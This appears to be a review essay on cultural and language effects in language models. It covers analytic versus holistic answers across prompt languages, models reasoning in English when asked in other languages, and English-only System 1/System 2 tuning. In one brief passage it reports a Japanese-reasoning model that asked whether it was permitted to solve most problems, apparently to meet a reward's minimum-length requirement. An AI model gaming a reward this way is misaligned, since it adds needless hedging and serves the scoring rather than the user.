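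In an exploratory analysis, Lu and colleagues added one sentence to the English prompts: "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more holistic and more group-minded, much like the answers to Chinese prompts. Luther and Brown found a similar effect in a values survey. Naming a country moved seven of eight models' answers closer to that country's, although the models had trouble matching China and Japan. These results suggest that a prompt's language may work partly as a clue to who is supposed to be answering. They also show that training hadn't confined these models to analytic answers in English.

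Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards don't transfer well to models. Researchers often measure effect size with *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. When one model answers the same questions 100 times, the standard deviation reflects only how much that model's answers vary. That can be very little, so even a small difference between averages can produce a large d. In a later study, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), two models' average ratings on a seven-point scale differed by 0.36, and d was 1.14, conventionally a large effect.

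### Sun and Wang's reply

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argued that the differences came from the particular models and tasks used. Lu and colleagues had used between 4 and 12 items per task and had not released them, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items per task, based on the same psychological scales. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3). They had the models give a reason for every answer and set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

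The table shows how much higher the answers were in Chinese than in English. The last column lists the models with a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Scale | Average difference, all models | Models that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation will improve | 0 to 1 | 0.005 | DeepSeek-V3 (+0.03), Qwen3 (+0.02) |
| Causes of behaviour | 1 to 7 | 0.023 | Qwen3 (+0.57), GPT-4.1 (−0.18), ERNIE 4.5 (−0.18) |
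| Judging arguments | Yes or no | 0.000 | None |
| Future of a relationship | 1 to 7 | −0.004 | GPT-4.1 (+0.23), Kimi K2 (−0.30) |

None of the four averages differed significantly from zero. On the first task, adding a remark that people often grow and change raised the answers by 0.165, about 30 times as much as switching to Chinese did. Sun and Wang also repeated the circles task with just four items, and ERNIE was the only model whose choices depended on the language.

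Several of their objections to the original study concern its method. Four arguments about things like cigarettes are too few to represent logical reasoning in general, and asking about them 100 times shows only how stable the answers to those four are. Two models are also too few to represent all models. Many of the psychological scales are public, so their questions are probably in the training data.

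Sun and Wang's other objections concern interpretation. A questionnaire about collectivism assumes that the respondent has a self, and they deny that a model has one. They think a model's answers may be statistical mimicry, and that a tendency is not intrinsic to the model if one sentence about being Chinese can change it. They add that even a real difference between languages could come from the subjects Chinese texts cover, from grammar or from the tokenizer. These objections matter more for people who cite the study as proof that models think like Americans or Chinese people than for Lu and colleagues, who told Dolan they don't believe models have culture as humans do.

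The reply also has serious problems. In the task about the causes of behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could easily have hidden the effect Sun and Wang were looking for. Sun and Wang's sample prompt also discourages the kind of difference the test is meant to detect, by instructing models not to assume anything about a character's cultural background and to give a neutral rating where the story lacks detail.

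It is also unclear what some of the tasks measured. The first is supposed to replace the scales for social orientation, but its sample question is about whether two people in conflict will get on better with time, which is a question about change. The task on judging arguments has separate results for "knowledge" and "reasoning" questions, and the models got only 40% and 34% of them right, although guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%.

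Finally, Sun and Wang used newer models, and Lu and Zhang had warned against generalising to other versions. The reply is good evidence that the effect is not robust to changes in wording and model, but not that the original result for GPT-4 was wrong.

### An American and a Chinese model compared

Hu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in both languages, running each combination of model and language 100 times. This design can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt's language.

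On triads, GPT-4o made more relational choices than ERNIE, with average scores of 8.10 and 6.04. If the American model resembled Americans and the Chinese model resembled Chinese people, ERNIE would have made more. The averages for the two languages were nearly the same, 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the language of the prompt did not bring out a different system of thought. However, the two models' scores shifted in opposite directions between languages, and the shifts nearly cancelled out in the averages. The table gives the scores for each combination of model and language. GPT-4o's two scores are calculated from the overall averages and ERNIE's scores.

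| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |

GPT-4o became more relational in Chinese, as the bilingual people from mainland China and Taiwan did, while ERNIE became less relational by almost as much. Language affected both models, but ERNIE's result contradicts the theory that Chinese makes models holistic.

The task on the causes of behaviour fits the theory slightly better. The models rated ten possible reasons why a worker kept arriving late. Group-related reasons scored 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English, while individual reasons scored 4.68 in Chinese and 4.74 in English. These differences are in the same direction as those found in people. However, ERNIE rated both kinds of reason higher than GPT-4o did, so its ratings don't simply favour one kind over the other.

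When describing pictures of complex scenes, the models mentioned an average of 10.9 objects in English and 10.1 in Chinese. Psychologists have found that Japanese people mention more of the background than Americans do, so Hu and colleagues call this a "cultural reversal". They also suggest a simpler explanation, that models write at greater length in English. Object counts are weak evidence about reasoning unless they are adjusted for length.

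Hu and colleagues think preference tuning may hide cultural differences by making models answer like cheerful assistants. When they asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally like to feel various calm, pleasant emotions, its answers had the highest possible score in all 100 runs. That looks like an effect of tuning, but they didn't test the models before and after it. Their comparison of GPT-4o and ERNIE also can't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in much more than how much English they were trained on.

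### Describing pictures in Japanese and English

Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, had models describe 5,000 photographs and used GPT-4o to label each description as holistic if it began with the background or analytic if it began with the main object. Word order alone can therefore make a description look holistic. GPT-4o's own description of a motorcycle by a beach began with the motorcycle in English and with the beach in Japanese. With the better-balanced of two labelling prompts, 19.8% of GPT-4o's English descriptions and 28.6% of its Japanese ones were labelled holistic.

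Sabir and colleagues then used machine translation to put descriptions that people had written in English into Japanese. The share that were holistic rose from 12.3% to 27.5%, then fell to 15.2% when they translated the Japanese back into English. The translations described the same things as the originals, so the rise came from the order in which Japanese sentences present things, not from more attention to the background. The rise was larger than the difference between GPT-4o's Japanese and English descriptions, so that difference could be entirely imitation.

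The labels are also uncertain. In a sample of 200 pictures, GPT-4o labelled 29% of its own Japanese descriptions holistic, while three native speakers labelled about 18% holistic. The subject of the picture mattered more than the language. For a set of photographs from Japan, 73.4% of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions and 57.6% of its English ones were holistic.

VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, gave holistic descriptions of only 16.9% of the 5,000 photographs, fewer than GPT-4o gave in either language. If training on Japanese produced a holistic style, VILA-JP should have given more of these descriptions. But VILA-JP is probably much smaller than GPT-4o, and Sabir and colleagues found that larger models tended to give more holistic descriptions in Japanese.

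### Looking at the explanations

Researchers can study reasoning style more directly by looking at how models explain their answers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated moral dilemmas from English into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. They had seven models reason step by step in each language before deciding whether an action was permissible. Another model, Llama 3.3, then labelled each explanation with the ethical theories it drew on and the stages it went through, such as working out who is affected or weighing the options.

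In Hindi and Urdu, the explanations relied more on duty and divine command, and gave more space to the people involved and the context. In English and Spanish, they relied more on consequences and social agreements, and gave more space to stating the decision and how to carry it out. This looks a little like the contrast between holistic and analytic thinking, but the Chinese explanations don't fit it. They were most like the German ones, spread fairly evenly across the stages.

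Even here, imitation is hard to rule out. A model may mention duty more in Hindi because Hindi writing on moral questions does, without giving duty any more weight in its decision. The models were also worse at following instructions in Hindi and Urdu, so some of the differences may reflect weaker command of the language. (Many models reason in English even when the question is in another language, which the next section covers.)

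### What would show a Western reasoning style

The table lists what each task measures directly and what else could explain a difference between languages.

| Task | What it measures directly | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Triads | Preference between two pairings | Which words occur together in each language |
| Causes of behaviour | Preference between explanations | A guess about who is supposed to be answering |
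| Absurd but valid arguments | Willingness to accept a conclusion | Different readings of the word for "valid" |
| Chance of change | A probability estimate | Different beliefs about friendship or marriage |
| Objects in a description | How many things the model mentions | Length |
| Start of a description | What the model mentions first | Word order |
| Labelled explanations | The content of the written reasoning | Imitation of moral writing |

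The absurd arguments come closest to measuring reasoning style, because judging them by logic gives a different answer from judging them by common sense. The test would be better if it also included arguments of the same form with sensible conclusions. A model that rejects only the absurd ones is letting content override form, while one that rejects the sensible ones just as often is bad at logic in that language or prone to saying no.

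A similar change would help with questions about the causes of behaviour. Suppose a model rates carelessness as a cause of the employee's lateness at 5 out of 7 in English and 4 in Chinese. The researcher then adds a train strike to the story. If the ratings fall to 4 and 3, the model gives the strike the same weight in both languages, and the original gap was only a preference. If the Chinese rating falls to 2, the model gives more weight to context in Chinese, which is what holistic thinking means. Asking only for a number would keep the order of the sentences from affecting the result.

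None of these studies shows that English-only data causes an analytic style, because none changed the training data while keeping everything else the same. Lu and colleagues' results fit a weaker idea, that English and Chinese texts contain different typical answers and a model trained on both reproduces each in its own language. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang therefore worries that if English training data makes models individualistic, people in Singapore and Malaysia who use them in English may absorb those values. But GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o strongly prefer relational pairs, which is evidence against the simplest version of claim C, in which more English means more analytic answers.

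The English-only and bilingual models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained would allow a more direct test of whether English makes models analytic. These models are probably too small to reason about scenarios such as an employee being late, but a researcher could still check whether learning Chinese alongside English moves "monkey" nearer to "panda" or to "banana".

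## Models that reason in English when asked in another language

Many current models write their reasoning traces in English whatever the language of the question. A model asked a question in Swahili, for example, may write several pages of reasoning in English before answering in Swahili. A program can easily identify the *reasoning language* of a trace, but that language is weak evidence of reasoning style.

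A Swahili speaker who can't read English can't check a model's English reasoning. Reasoning in English rather than Swahili might also make the answer better or worse.

### Why traces end up in English

Developers usually teach a model to write long reasoning traces by fine-tuning it on questions with worked reasoning, then using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers where a program can check them, as in maths problems. Most of the worked examples are in English. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) notes that good traces are rare in languages other than English and Chinese.

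Reinforcement learning can then shift the remaining traces to English, even if the reward doesn't depend on language. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and each answer gets a score. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

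Suppose a model attempts a Japanese maths problem eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reasons in English four times and gets three right, and in Japanese four times and gets one right. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The advantage averages +0.5 for the English attempts and −0.5 for the Japanese ones. Training therefore favours reasoning in English, and after enough rounds the model may stop reasoning in Japanese.

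Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, saw this in two small R1-Distill models, Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its larger model R1. They trained the models on maths questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and rewarded only correct answers. Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 37.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 58.6% to 65.4% for the larger. But in eight of the nine languages other than English, neither model produced any response with both the trace and the answer in the user's language. The exception was Chinese, in which both models had reasoned fairly well before training.

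### How often models switch

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at which languages open models use by default. In over 90% of cases, two of the larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote the trace in English and the answer in the language of the question.

Telling a model which language to reason in often fails. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, put 370 maths and science questions into 11 languages and told six models which one to reason in. On problems from AIME, a hard American maths competition for school pupils, a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model used the requested language 46% of the time.

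That average covers every combination of languages, including requests for French reasoning about a Thai question. When the question and the requested reasoning were in the same language, the average was about 67%, but it varied widely by language. The model reasoned in Russian almost every time and in Telugu 97% of the time, but in French only 3% of the time, writing English instead. For Japanese questions, it mostly wrote Chinese. The amount of training text can't explain this pattern, because the web has far more French than Telugu.

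Qi and colleagues got much better results by starting the trace themselves with a sentence, written in the requested language, saying that the reasoning would be in that language. The model usually continued in that language. The table shows averages over all 11 languages before and after this change. The science questions are at graduate level.

| Model (32B) | Test | Traces in the requested language (%) | Correct answers (%) |
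|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | School maths | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| R1-Distill | Competition maths | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| R1-Distill | Science | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 | School maths | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Competition maths | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Science | 32.8 → 94.7 | 53.6 → 39.8 |

### What reasoning in the user's language costs

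The inserted sentence reduced both models' correct answers in competition maths by about a third, but made little difference in school maths. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found the same pattern with other models. The models answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English than when they reasoned in the language of the question. This advantage was much larger on graduate-level science than on school maths, and larger for languages with less training text.

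Tam and colleagues started the models' reasoning traces in either English or the language of the question for 500 maths problems of mixed difficulty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and for QwQ-32B alone.

| Question | Four models, English trace | Four models, own-language trace | QwQ-32B, English trace | QwQ-32B, own-language trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
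| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| Spanish | 88.0 | 72.5 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| Japanese | 84.9 | 66.3 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 65.2 |
| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 | 67.8 | 55.6 |

Mistranslated questions can skew most parallel tests, but these comparisons avoid that problem because the model gets the same translation whichever language it reasons in. How much scores drop depends heavily on the model. QwQ-32B scored no lower when it reasoned in Spanish, while the weakest of the four models fell from 80.2% to 46.8%.

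The Swahili row reflects difficulty both in understanding the language and in reasoning in it. Even with an English trace, the models did far worse than on Chinese questions, probably because they often misunderstood the Swahili. Barua and colleagues separated the two problems by comparing three conditions: everything in English, a foreign question with English reasoning, and a foreign question with reasoning in the same language. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on 20,000 English traces and tested it on the same set of 500 maths problems. It solved 94.6% in English, 90.2% when the questions were in Telugu and the reasoning in English, and 30.0% when both were in Telugu. The model therefore lost about 4 points from having to understand Telugu and another 60 from having to reason in it.

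Increasing model size improved understanding of other languages much more than reasoning in them. In a family of R1-Distill models, the 32-billion-parameter version understood most of the nine foreign languages nearly as well as English. Reasoning in them instead of English still lowered its accuracy on competition maths by 28.8% on average. It did no better in any of these languages than a 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English.

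Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter model. With English traces, 47.6% of the errors were faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% were breakdowns in the writing, such as endless repetition. With traces in the user's language, breakdowns rose to 11.3% of errors. Some of the lost accuracy therefore has little to do with reasoning and comes from the model's inability to sustain a long text in that language.

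More training in the language can help, at least if the model hasn't already learned to reason in English. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 1,000 traces translated into the target language and compared it with one trained on 20,000 English traces. When reasoning in Telugu, the model trained on translated traces solved 15.3% of competition problems, compared with 3.3% for the other, and scored 34.0% on general exam questions, compared with 15.5%. In French, the 20,000 English traces worked better. Qi and colleagues started from a finished R1-Distill model. Training on 100 translated examples was enough to make it reason in Thai or Telugu nearly every time, but its accuracy fell. Using 250 examples didn't reliably help.

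A model that reasons in English has to translate the question first, and it can make mistakes in doing so. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to estimate what share of QwQ-32B's wrong answers came from translation mistakes that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. In school maths, the share was 77% for languages with little training text and 30% for those with plenty. English reasoning still made fewer errors overall, but these results suggest that a model that could reason well in Swahili would do better on Swahili questions than one that has to translate them into English.

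For maths, users of most of these models have to choose between more correct answers and a trace they can read. A readable trace seems worth less if the answer is wrong more often, although a pupil who wants to learn the method might disagree. Qi and colleagues didn't test whether readable traces help users catch mistakes.

It is unclear how large this loss is in the best current models, because all these studies used open models, most of them from 2025. In *HealMed*, the medical test described earlier, GPT-5.4's written answers scored 4.35 out of 5 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, slightly above its 4.31 in six languages with more text. But *HealMed* didn't examine which language the model reasoned in, so GPT-5.4 may reason well in Swahili, or it may just understand it well and reason in English.

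### Rewarding the user's language

If rewarding only correct answers drives out other languages, one remedy is to also reward the model for using the user's language. Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of this, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the user's language. In the earlier example with eight attempts, the four Japanese ones would earn 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.325. The English ones would earn 0.9 three times and 0 once, an average of 0.675, so training would still favour English. This reward favours Japanese only if the model's accuracy in Japanese is less than about 11 percentage points below its accuracy in English, because the 0.1 bonus must be larger than 0.9 times the difference.

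Their own reward is much stricter. A response scores −1 if any other language appears in the trace or the answer. Otherwise a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores between 1 and 2, depending on how closely the intermediate results match those in a correct English trace by the same model. In the example, all four English attempts would score −1, so training would favour the Japanese ones. The table gives results for the larger model, averaged over ten languages.

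| Reward | Trace and answer in the user's language (%) | Correct (%) | Correct and in the user's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6 | 58.6 | 18.0 |
| Correct answers only | 18.2 | 65.4 | 12.3 |
| Mild language bonus | 75.1 | 58.6 | 45.0 |
| Strict, one round | 96.9 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Strict, two rounds | 96.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The mild bonus worked erratically: 91% of responses to Japanese questions were in Japanese, but none of those to Korean questions were in Korean. It didn't prevent the smaller model's collapse into English at all. The strict reward worked in almost every language, but accuracy improved less than when only correct answers were rewarded. The difference is clearest after one round, when the models in the table had trained on comparable amounts of data. The model trained with the strict reward was then no more accurate than before training, whereas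 rewarding only correct answers had added nearly seven points. A second round recovered most of the difference.

The part of the reward that compares traces can change the language a model reasons in without changing its style of reasoning. It trains the model to reach the same intermediate results in French as in English. This is sensible for maths, where it raised accuracy. If a developer did the same for advice about family duties, French users would get a trace they could read, but its reasoning would still follow the English version.

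### A Japanese case study

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes shows. If none of the eight attempts is in Japanese, a language reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing about language from them. Jinnai (2026) encountered this problem in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* when training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to reason in Japanese. After brief fine-tuning on translated traces and 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for Japanese, only six of 192 traces contained any Japanese.

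The same approach worked within a few hundred steps on a version of the model that had further pretraining in Japanese. The final model wrote all its traces in Japanese, even when the instructions were in English. It roughly matched English-reasoning models on most English tests of maths, science and coding, but did worse on the Japanese versions of a science test and a maths test. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training questions were in English. Jinnai concludes that reasoning in Japanese isn't worthwhile at present for ability alone, and that its value is in letting Japanese speakers read and check the traces.

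How much a model loses by reasoning in a language other than English may depend on the language. Jinnai cites a study by Gurgurov and colleagues that moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little reported loss. These languages are much closer to English than Japanese is.

About 85% of the Japanese traces also began with the question of whether the model was allowed to solve this kind of problem. According to Jinnai, the reward required traces of at least ten tokens, and the question was an easy way to reach that minimum. The traces were also far shorter than Qwen 3's (1,646 characters against 11,963 in one example), probably because the training penalised long ones, though Japanese also needs fewer characters than English to say the same thing. A difference between English and Japanese traces, even one that looks like Japanese politeness, can thus come from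 a detail of the training rather than from either culture.

Tam and colleagues were less cautious about such differences, suggesting that each language activates problem-solving habits "culturally embedded" in it. In their study, when a trace started in Chinese, models tended to split problems into smaller goals more often (a correlation of 0.51), and when it started in English, they tended to work backwards from the answer more often (0.30). But Saji and colleagues found more of both habits in English traces than in others, along with more checking and backtracking. A simpler explanation is that models reason most elaborately in the languages of their example traces. Neither habit is especially analytic or holistic in the psychologists' sense.

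### Whether models "think" in English internally

A Japanese trace doesn't rule out English-like processing inside the model. A model computes each token in a series of layers. Researchers can inspect the intermediate layers with a *logit lens*, which turns a layer's numbers into words as if it were the last layer. If a model translates from French to Chinese and its middle layers yield English words, that suggests it passes through something like English. But the middle layers may instead represent concepts shared by all languages, with the lens yielding English words because those lie nearest to the shared concepts in a model trained mostly on English. Saji and colleagues summarise earlier studies as supporting a mixture of the two, in which the model uses a largely language-neutral space that leans towards English.

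In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three R1-Distill models reason in the language of the question. They cut the reasoning traces off at various points and had the models answer immediately. In languages such as English, French and Chinese, the models could solve about a fifth of the school maths problems with no trace. They could also often give the right answer before it appeared in the trace. They did this less in Swahili and Telugu, and hardly at all on competition problems in any language.

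In all 11 languages, the correct answer emerged across the models' layers in much the same way. The internal states tended to follow those for the English version of the problem, especially in languages with plenty of training text and on problems the model got right. This suggests that changing the language of a trace may leave much of the underlying computation unchanged. It also means that on easy problems a trace can be partly a write-up of an answer the model already has, which makes it less useful for checking how the model reached that answer.

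Jinnai's results fit this fairly well. According to the logit lens, the Japanese-reasoning model closely resembled the model it came from in most layers, but its last few layers shifted towards non-English words, while the earlier model's shifted towards English. However, the lens is imperfect, and Jinnai couldn't reliably separate Japanese from Chinese because they share many characters. English-like processing of a maths problem also isn't evidence of Western values.

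### Choosing a language for each question

English isn't the best reasoning language for every question. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared English and non-English reasoning traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on school maths. For 3% to 9% of the problems, depending on the language, the model found the right answer only when it reasoned in a language other than English. Some of this is chance, because a second attempt in English would also solve some problems that the first one missed.

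Ye and colleagues then trained a family of models, called x1, to choose a language for each question. They first taught each original model to reason in 30 languages, using its own translations of its traces on 200 questions. For each of several thousand maths and cultural questions, they compared a trace in English with one in another language and kept the one that led to the better answer, using an AI judge to compare answers to the cultural questions. They then trained the original model on the traces they had kept. All the training traces came from the models themselves, so any improvement shouldn't come from new facts.

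The gains in maths were small. Accuracy on school problems rose by about 1.1 points for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models and by 0.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model. On competition problems, the three models gained 1.1, 3.9 and 0.6 points respectively.

The cultural tests were FORK, which covers food customs, and CulturalBench, which covers everyday norms in 45 countries and regions. All the questions were in English, so a model might read an English question about Korea, reason in Korean and answer in English. Ye and colleagues also tested the models with the reasoning trace switched off. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained over the original.

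| Model | FORK, with trace | FORK, no trace | CulturalBench, with trace | CulturalBench, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| 14B | 2.9 | −1.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 32B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The columns without a trace serve as a check, because the reasoning language can't affect an answer that has no written reasoning. For the two smaller models, nearly all the gains appear only with a trace, which supports the idea that the choice of language helped. The largest model gained more without a trace than with one, so its small improvement may come simply from practice on cultural questions.

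Ye and colleagues argue that reasoning in a culture's own language has an advantage that larger models can't remove. Their evidence is that when x1 switched languages on the cultural tests, the switches corrected more answers than they made wrong, by a similar margin at every model size. But the overall gain for the largest model is only 0.7 points, which is weak evidence that reasoning in English has a permanent limit.

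They also used GPT-5-mini to check the cultural facts in the models' traces. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 47.7% of the relevant facts were judged correct before the training and 53.4% after it, and the trained model mentioned fewer facts per trace. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount. Facts learned from Korean text may well be easier for a model to recall when it reasons about Korea in Korean, much as models often fail to recall in Persian what they learned in English.

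### Do English traces carry Western assumptions?

For example, a woman in Dodoma might ask in Swahili what to do when her *baba mdogo* wants her to pay his son's school fees. A model that reasons in English will probably write "uncle", which loses the sense of a junior father. Most English texts about uncles who ask for money come from societies where people owe an uncle fairly little. The rest of the model's reasoning might then favour setting boundaries and protecting her savings, and the model would translate that conclusion back into good Swahili.

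To test this, a researcher would put her question to one model many times, in the same Swahili words, and change only the reasoning language. If the model advises payment in 30% of answers with English traces and 50% with Swahili ones, the reasoning language has affected the advice. A third condition with French traces would help to explain why. If French also produced 50%, the change would come from leaving English rather than from anything particular to Swahili. A change isn't necessarily an improvement, so the researcher would also have to ask Tanzanians what they would advise. She would have to exclude answers in which the model had misunderstood the question or lost track of its reasoning. Editing the traces, for example by replacing "uncle" with "junior father", would help to show whether their wording affects the advice.

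None of the studies here does all of this. Farid and colleagues' study of translated moral dilemmas, described in the previous section, comes close in subject, but it changed the language of the question and the reasoning together.

Tam and colleagues ran an experiment closer in design on CulturalBench, starting the reasoning traces either in English or in each country's most widely spoken language. They conclude that reasoning in the local language benefits cultural tasks, but they report clear gains in only two regions, 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 in Oceania. The gain in Oceania is puzzling, because English is the most widely spoken language in Australia and New Zealand.

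The table shows that Jinnai's model, after learning to reason in Japanese, did worse on cultural tests than the model it came from, which usually reasons in English or a mixture of languages.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgements from Japan | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Everyday moral judgements from English-speaking countries, in Japanese translation | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 97.9 | 85.8 |

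Scores on the Japanese tests did not rise, though they should have if English traces had been distorting the model's answers about Japan. Jinnai's explanation is that training heavy in maths and coding made the model worse at social judgement in general, which fits the drop on the Western questions. So the result shows only that reasoning in Japanese didn't help enough to make up for the side effects of this training, not that it is bad for cultural questions.

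When models reason in a language other than English, they often lose a large share of their correct answers on hard maths problems, but on cultural questions the effect ranges from a modest gain to a loss that probably has another cause. A developer could reasonably let a model reason in English about algebra and in Korean about Korean manners.

But most of these cultural questions, such as which utensil people use for a dish, have a right answer. Higher scores on them mean that the model recalled local facts better, which helps it serve people but doesn't show whose values it holds. The claim that English reasoning traces push models towards Western opinions is plausible but almost untested so far.

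## Tuning a reasoning style with English-only examples

Reasoning-style tuning is the best place to look for a Western style learned from English examples. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) used only English examples to tune models towards either fast, intuitive answers (System 1) or slow, deliberate ones (System 2). They wanted to know which style suits which task, and did not study culture.

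### Making the pairs

The researchers began with ten mental shortcuts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. These include the bandwagon effect (believing something because many others do), status quo bias (preferring to leave things as they are) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). For each shortcut, an expert wrote one question with two answers. For the bandwagon effect, the question is why someone chose an Apple phone. The System 1 answer is that everyone they know has one, "so it must be the best". The System 2 answer is that they compared features and chose the phone that suited their needs.

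GPT-4o then expanded these examples into 2,000 questions with two answers each. It was instructed to show the reasoning in its answers, because in early trials, examples that focused on the outcome had done little to guide the models. The System 1 answers therefore include reasoning too, and aren't snap replies. In one, the speaker explains at some length that they judge all later travel deals against the first one they see.

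At first, the System 2 answers were much longer than the System 1 answers, so a model tuned on them might have learned only to write more. Whenever two answers differed by more than 15 tokens, GPT-4o rewrote them to similar lengths. The final answers averaged 82 tokens for System 1 and 84 for System 2. Three of the paper's authors served as the experts who checked the data, and they revised about 20% of the answers.

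Ziabari and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. For System 2 tuning, they labeled the deliberate answer in every pair as better than the intuitive one. For System 1 tuning, they swapped the labels. They also trained seven models on mixtures, labeling the deliberate answer as better in some pairs and the intuitive answer as better in the rest.

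### What the tuning changed

They tested the models on 13 English benchmarks: six of arithmetic, two of symbol manipulation and five of common sense. The table shows how many percentage points Llama gained or lost on six of them. AddSub and SingleEq contain short arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has school maths problems with more steps. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. CSQA covers everyday knowledge, and SIQA covers social situations.

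| Test | Untuned score (%) | System 2, DPO | System 2, SimPO | System 1, DPO | System 1, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 82.5 | +7.4 | +7.7 | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| SingleEq | 90.7 | +3.7 | +3.8 | −13.5 | −3.3 |
| GSM8K | 78.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| StrategyQA | 67.6 | −6.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| CSQA | 71.4 | 0.0 | −1.8 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| SIQA | 71.1 | −3.2 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

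System 2 tuning helped with arithmetic, and System 1 tuning helped slightly with common sense. The mixed models fell in between, and their accuracy changed steadily as the share of deliberate answers among the preferred ones rose.

The common-sense gains are small but consistent. CSQA has about 1,200 questions, so the 1.4-point gain is about 17 more right answers. Llama improved on all five common-sense tests with both methods.

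The large drop on StrategyQA is harder to interpret because it appeared only with DPO. Llama lost 0.2 points with SimPO, which used the same pairs. Mistral lost 8.6 points with DPO and 1.7 with SimPO. If slow thinking were bad for these questions, both methods should have lowered scores by similar amounts. StrategyQA questions also take several unstated steps to answer, so deliberation ought to help. Perhaps the DPO model hedged so much that it answered yes-or-no questions incorrectly.

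The arithmetic gains may also be narrower than they look. System 2 tuning added over seven points on AddSub but less than one on GSM8K, where problems take more steps. On the AddSub problems that only the System 2 model solved, the correct answers tended to have more digits after the decimal point. The tuning may have taught the model more about handling decimals carefully than about working through long problems.

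System 2 models also used more hedging words, gave lower probabilities to the tokens they wrote, and produced longer final answers even though lengths were matched in training. A cautious tone could explain most of these differences without any change in reasoning, but tone alone is unlikely to improve arithmetic.

### Where a cultural bias could enter

Ziabari and colleagues tested the models only in English and didn't compare them with people from any country, so it isn't known whether this tuning made the models more Western. The following analysis describes how it could have, but isn't a result of their experiment.

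Preference tuning trains a model mostly on the differences between the two answers in a pair, so the model can pick up a cultural bias from this tuning only if that bias is more common in one of the two styles.

The choice of shortcuts could create such a link. The list treats following other people or one's own habits as a mistake that careful thinkers should avoid. In the experts' examples, deliberate people read reviews, research a stock or compare features, but none of them asks a relative for advice or considers how the decision affects anyone else.

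Suppose this pattern runs through all 2,000 questions, and the woman in Dodoma asks the tuned model about her uncle and the school fees. A System 1 answer would be that families always help with school fees, while a System 2 answer would compare the fees with the price of the land. System 2 tuning would then reduce the weight the model gives to family custom, and System 1 tuning would increase it.

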